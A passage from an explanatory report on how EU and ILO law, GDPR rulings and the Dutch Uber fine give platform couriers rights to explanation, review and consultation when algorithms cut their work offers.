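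Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of "any decision taken or supported by an automated decision-making system", and to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it. The courier's difficulty is that this wording suggests a single decision. But recital 49 of the preamble describes the right as covering "a decision, the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". Recitals create no rights, though courts use them to interpret the articles. This one fits the case so closely that a court would probably let the courier ask about the whole month. National parliaments could remove the doubt by copying the phrase into their own laws.

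The platform must give written reasons for more serious decisions without waiting for a request, no later than the day the decision takes effect. These include decisions to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, which a human must make under Article 10.

Whether the courier benefits depends on what counts as restricting an account. Under recital 46, the term covers anything a platform does to limit how much someone can work through the app, and the recital expressly mentions access to "work assignments". On a broad reading, a cut in offers is a restriction, so the platform broke the law by sending no message and letting software decide. But if every lost order counted, people would have to make thousands of decisions an hour, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

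A sensible rule would count only changes in a courier's own standing, such as a move to a lower priority group, as restrictions on access to work. It would exclude the effects of a quiet October or an influx of new couriers, even if the courier lost just as much work. The rule is harder to apply to a score that changes every day, because a courier could lose a third of their offers through thirty small falls in the score, none of which looks like a restriction. Judging the cumulative effect over a month would work better than judging each fall separately.

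The courier, or a representative acting for them where national law allows it, can also ask the platform to review a decision. The platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. If a reviewer finds that the app wrongly recorded ten refusals, they can correct the record but cannot recreate October's orders, so compensation might be the only remedy for the €400.

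The time limits suit a suspension better than a gradual loss of work. Read literally, they require the platform to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of adopting it, but also give it two weeks to reply to a request. A courier who notices the problem at the end of the month may make that request after the correction deadline has passed. This should not cancel the right to redress, but it suggests that the drafters had a sudden, visible decision in mind.

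Some self-employed couriers may not have these rights to an explanation and a review. Article 11 excludes "business users", a category from an earlier EU regulation on traders who offer goods or services to consumers through online platforms. That regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. It is debatable whether a courier who cannot set prices or choose customers is such a trader, but platforms have an incentive to argue that they are.

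### Who has a say before the rule changes

Consultation is most useful before a change takes effect, because reviewing thousands of individual results afterwards is slow. Suppose a platform plans to raise the weight it gives to acceptance rates from 10% to 30%. An expert working for the couriers could apply the new weights to last month's orders and show who would lose income. The couriers' representatives could then ask the platform not to count refusals made for safety reasons, before anyone has lost income.

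Under Article 13, platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated systems or change them substantially. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. EU law defines consultation as an exchange of views and a dialogue, so the platform can still go ahead over the representatives' objections.

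Only platform workers with an employment relationship have this right to be consulted. In recital 54, the European Union accepts that automated systems affect self-employed people's earning opportunities in a similar way, but it treats consultation as a right specific to workers. Self-employed couriers have a weaker opportunity to comment under Article 8, which requires platforms to seek the views of everyone who works through them when assessing risks to personal data. A courier could use this to object to a new use of acceptance records, but not to a proposal to give distance more weight when assigning work.

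Employment status therefore affects whether couriers have a say in the rule, as well as their sick pay. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, Article 5 presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent contractors. A courier reclassified as an employee would gain a say through their representatives. If there are none, the platform only has to inform its employed workers directly.

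The argument for excluding self-employed workers from consultation is that businesses normally decide how to choose their suppliers without consulting them. This is reasonable for a plumber with many customers, but less convincing when one company controls most of the local orders and can change thousands of incomes by adjusting a weight in its assignment algorithm. Consultation is meant to balance that power, which is the same whether the workers are employees or self-employed.

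### Where the Directive applies after the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring the Directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three that had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. On 3 December, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that four had met it. Haász (2026), summarising the same report, lists those three and Lithuania.

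Lithuania accounts for the whole difference. It may have completed its law at the last moment, or the earlier count may have missed it. A blog post, Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), gives a much lower figure, reporting that the Directive was not fully in force in any country in mid-October. This is compatible with the later counts, because a parliament can adopt a law months before it takes effect, and some may have acted after October. Four is the best figure for how many countries met the deadline, but workers in some of those countries may not yet be able to use every right in the Directive.

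The count also depends on how much of the Directive a country must have adopted to be included. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the requirements. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) report in *Employees without Employers* that Germany's upper house of parliament had called on the government to produce a draft law before the deadline.

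On the day of the deadline, a vice-president of the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Such cases take years, so fines are unlikely to help workers whose offers fell this autumn.

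The delay matters because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot create a review procedure themselves. A courier in Italy can rely on a national law written for this purpose, while one in Germany has to rely mainly on data protection law and existing employment law.

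### ILO Convention 193

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and workers negotiate labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. The *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), or Convention 193, applies to platform workers whatever their employment status, although a country may exclude limited categories after consulting employers and workers.

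Article 13 requires platforms to disclose less than the Directive does about the rule that assigns work. Platforms must tell workers before they start that automated systems monitor them, evaluate them or generate decisions about their work, and how far these systems affect working conditions or access to work. They need not disclose the systems' main parameters or the importance of those parameters. A platform could probably comply by telling couriers what they already know, that software assigns all orders and that this strongly affects their earnings.

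Article 14 requires governments to ensure "responsible use" of these systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work. Those rights include freedom from discrimination and the right to bargain collectively. A union could use the article to argue against a score that penalises strikers, but the article sets out no procedure for consulting workers before a platform changes a rule.

Article 15 entitles workers, on request, to a written explanation of "significant decisions that adversely impact their working arrangements and access to work". They can get a review, where appropriate, only if a decision leaves money unpaid, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. Platforms must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in both the explanation and the review.

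The table applies these provisions to four events. The entries for the Directive assume that a country has adopted it and that the courier is not a business user.

| What happens | Explanation under the Directive | Review under the Directive | Explanation under Convention 193 | Review under Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order goes to another courier | On request | On request | Probably not | No |
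| Offers fall by a third | Probably, on request | Probably, on request | Only if a significant decision caused it | No |
| The platform withholds pay | Automatic, in writing | On request | Unclear | On request |
| The platform suspends the account | Automatic, in writing | On request | On request, in writing | On request |

The courier might therefore learn why offers fell but have no right under the Convention to have the decision reviewed. Couriers whose accounts are suspended do have that right. Leaving out cuts in offers is a serious omission, because a platform can deprive people of most of their income without suspending them, and a courier who gets ten offers a month is hardly better off than one whose account is suspended.

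The limit has a practical reason. Far more workers have a bad month than lose an account, and many countries that might join the treaty have small labour inspectorates. The treaty could have addressed this with a threshold, for example by granting a review to anyone whose offers per logged-in hour fall by more than a quarter compared with others in the same zone.

Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that the Convention becomes binding only after countries ratify it and it enters into force. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, so one adopted in June 2026 could not be binding before mid-2027. For now, the Convention can influence national laws but gives couriers no rights they can enforce.

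### What the Amsterdam rulings decided about ride assignment

The GDPR already applies directly in every EU country. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When an exception allows such a decision, for example because a contract requires it, the company must normally offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result. People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions.

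The software assigns orders without human involvement, so the dispute is over whether the effect on the courier is significant. Losing one €5 order is not significant, but losing €400 a month probably is for someone who was earning €1,200. Treating each order separately would leave the courier without this protection, however large the total loss.

Drivers, most of them British, sued Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola in Amsterdam for access to their data. In March 2021, the district court held that the drivers had not shown that Uber's automatic matching of drivers and passengers affected them significantly. But it ordered Ola to explain the system that automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings.

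In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's automated ride assignment and pricing significantly affected drivers, so Uber had to give them meaningful information about how these systems used their data. The court also required Ola to explain the earnings profiles and fraud scores it used in assigning work. Drivers were entitled to know which factors counted and roughly how much weight each had, but not to see the code.

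This ruling is the most helpful one for the courier because the court treated assignment as a process that determines income, rather than considering whether each ride matters. The ruling binds only the parties, and courts in other countries may disagree, though they apply the same regulation. It also concerns how the system works in general, so Uber could explain every factor in its matching and still leave a driver unsure why offers fell in a particular October.

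### The Dutch fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts and telling the drivers too little about it. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. According to the authority, the software also blocked some drivers permanently because their ratings stayed low.

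*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that these blocks counted as automated decisions under the GDPR because no human took part at any stage and a blocked driver could not earn anything through the app. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

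Uber has appealed the fine. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says fraud suspensions are usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, a figure that leaves out temporary suspensions and other years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, reports that the regulator did not give its own total. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge Uber's objection.

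The fine is about deactivation, so it does not establish that automatic assignment is unlawful. A suspended driver can point to a decision and the date their income stopped, while the courier with a third fewer offers would first have to show that the software caused the drop. If the appeal fails, the fine will give platforms a strong reason to put a person in charge of suspensions. But it may also make less visible penalties more attractive, such as discouraging refusals by sending fewer offers instead of blocking the account.

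A nominal human role could also weaken the protection. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and Wolters Kluwer points out that it may not apply when a human participates, even if the software's recommendation had considerable influence. An employee who approves 200 recommended suspensions in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each. Regulators do not have to accept such brief reviews as real involvement, but they have to investigate to discover them. The Directive avoids this problem by also covering decisions that software "supports" but does not make.

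### Public registers and Meituan's published rules

All of these rights depend on someone making a request or a platform sending a notice. Privacy International, a London campaign group, proposes that platforms keep a public register of the algorithms they use to manage workers. Each entry would describe in plain language what a system does, which factors it uses and how important they are. Anyone could read the register, including researchers, journalists and people deciding whether to sign up.

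Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, has voluntarily published some of its rules. In 2021 it explained that its software makes four estimates of how long a delivery should take and uses the longest as the deadline. Meituan also named factors it considers when assigning orders, such as how much time a courier has to spare and how well a new order fits the courier's route.

Meituan's deadline rule is specific enough for outsiders to test. If couriers could see the four estimates, they could check that the app used the longest. The description of how the app assigns orders is much less useful to a courier whose offers have fallen, because it lists two factors without their weights, so almost any result would be consistent with it. Many register entries could have the same weakness.

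A register also prevents a company from choosing which systems to mention, as it can in its own announcements, and a standard format lets readers compare platforms. If the register keeps old versions, the courier could see that the platform changed its treatment of refusals on 1 October. An announcement on a company website may disappear or stay online long after the software has changed.

Neither approach guarantees that the description is true. Foodinho told Italy's data protection authority that refusals did not affect access to work, while its training slides described penalties for them. To check a published rule, an inspector would need records of actual assignments and a way to analyse them, such as the method Chen and Sun used on the freight platform. If a register listed ratings as a minor factor but ratings decided nearly every assignment in the records, the platform would have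 to explain the difference.

Registers and published rules only let people find out what the rule is. They don't explain what happened to a particular courier, provide someone to review it, or give couriers a say. They are most useful as a starting point for people who also have rights to these things, since a courier who knows that refusals count can ask how many the platform recorded.

### Gaming, trade secrets and explanations that tell workers little

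Platforms object that workers will exploit a rule once they know it. Some evidence supports this. When Chinese platforms gave orders to whoever tapped first, every courier knew the rule, and some bought devices to tap for them. Couriers who know that the nearest person gets the order might fake their location, which would take work away from honest colleagues.

Secrecy does little to prevent gaming in either example, because workers can guess that speed or distance matters. The platforms in China solved the tapping problem by changing the rule. Gaming is also harmless when it means doing what the platform wants, such as working at midday to raise a score on Platform X.

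The objection is stronger for fraud detection. According to Sterling, Uber's software suspended drivers whom it suspected of taking detours to raise the fare. If the threshold were 20% extra distance and drivers knew it, a dishonest driver could add 1.9 km to every 10 km trip without being suspended. A platform can reasonably keep such a threshold out of a public register, but it can still tell a suspended driver that the route on a particular trip was 3 km too long, so that the driver can explain, for example, that the police had closed the road.

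Companies also say that disclosure would give trade secrets to competitors. Article 9 of the Directive has no exception for trade secrets, but it requires platforms to disclose only the main parameters and their importance, not code or forecasts. A rival probably could not copy a dispatch system from that information. Lyft employees have already published the main components of the company's matching score, and Platform X shows drivers its whole priority formula.

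The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the companies' attempts to withhold explanations on this ground. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about automated credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests. Article 21 of the Directive also lets national courts order platforms to produce confidential evidence, with measures to protect it. A judge can therefore examine a sensitive model without making it public, which answers most of the objection.

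The objection that disclosure may not tell workers anything useful is harder to answer. Dubal argues that an explanation becomes less useful once the formula changes. A system may also combine hundreds of inputs, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the court held that providing a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. Even with a clear, accurate list of factors, the courier might not know why they lost €400.

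To explain the drop better, the platform could rerun October's assignments with the courier's September score and count the offers. If the courier would have received 270 offers instead of 200, the lower score accounts for about 70 of the 100 lost offers. The other 30 would have other causes, such as lower demand. The platform could then list what lowered the score, and the courier could dispute a refusal that the app had recorded by mistake.

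Researchers do essentially this when they replay old orders under a new rule, so a company that keeps its records should be able to do it too. The result would answer the courier's question, but only as an estimate. It assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way, and if several things changed at once, the share due to each depends partly on the order in which the platform tests them. Platforms would also need to keep past scores and assignments for perhaps a year, rather than delete them as Glovo did with shift data in Italy.

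### Can one person's right reveal a pattern?

Even a good individual explanation may not reveal unfairness that appears only across a group. Suppose a platform with 1,000 couriers gives acceptance rates more weight, while demand stays the same. Monthly offers fall from 300 to 200 each for the 300 couriers who refuse most often. For the other 700, they rise from 300 to about 343 each, so the overall average is still 300.

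If each of the 300 asks about a lost order, each learns that someone else had a higher score, but not that 299 others had the same experience. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 couriers are women, and that 90 of them lose offers because women more often refuse trips to places that feel unsafe at night. Then 45% of the women lose offers, compared with about 26% of the men. This could be evidence of indirect discrimination, but no courier could find it in their own file.

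Article 17 of the Directive covers information about groups. Representatives and authorities can get the number of people working through a platform and the average hours and income of those who work regularly. In this example the averages would hide the problem, because the gains cancel out the losses. Representatives can ask for clarification and further details, but the article does not clearly entitle them to a breakdown by acceptance rate or sex.

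Article 10 is more promising. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. However, the company carries out the evaluation itself, and couriers who have lost a third of their offers could wait two years for it. Article 10 would be more useful if platforms also had to test any substantial change a month or two after making it.

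Evaluations may also miss some bias. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin, disability, health, religion or union membership. The ban keeps companies from identifying union members this way, but it also prevents them from estimating these characteristics to check for bias. Sex is not on the list, so the comparison in the example would be possible. For the listed characteristics, an independent researcher would probably have to ask workers to volunteer the information.

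Workers can also use their individual rights to pool data. Article 9 lets them have their data, including ratings, sent directly to a third party free of charge, and Article 20 requires platforms to provide a private channel for workers to contact each other. A union could invite couriers in one zone to share their offers and refusals for September and October. If couriers who often refused offers received a third fewer in October while the rest received more, a change in the treatment of refusals would be a more likely cause than a quiet month. The audit of 258 British drivers' records showed that pooling data can work, though it takes a lot of effort.

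The Dutch fine is an example of individual complaints becoming a collective case. The human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme submitted the French drivers' complaints together, and the Swiss group PersonalData.io helped drivers request data about the decisions. The regulator could then investigate Uber's systems directly instead of relying on what each driver had received. PersonalData.io is now preparing a class action for compensation. The drivers first complained in 2020 and waited six years for a decision, which is still under appeal.

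Article 19 of the Directive would give organisations of this kind a clearer role by letting them bring or support cases for one or more workers. A court could also use its power to order evidence under Article 21 to compare the courier with everyone else logged in to the same zone in October. The explanation given to the courier would still matter, because it can reveal a mistaken refusal or a wrong rating. But finding out whether the rule treats a whole group unfairly requires the records of couriers who gained offers as well as those who lost them.
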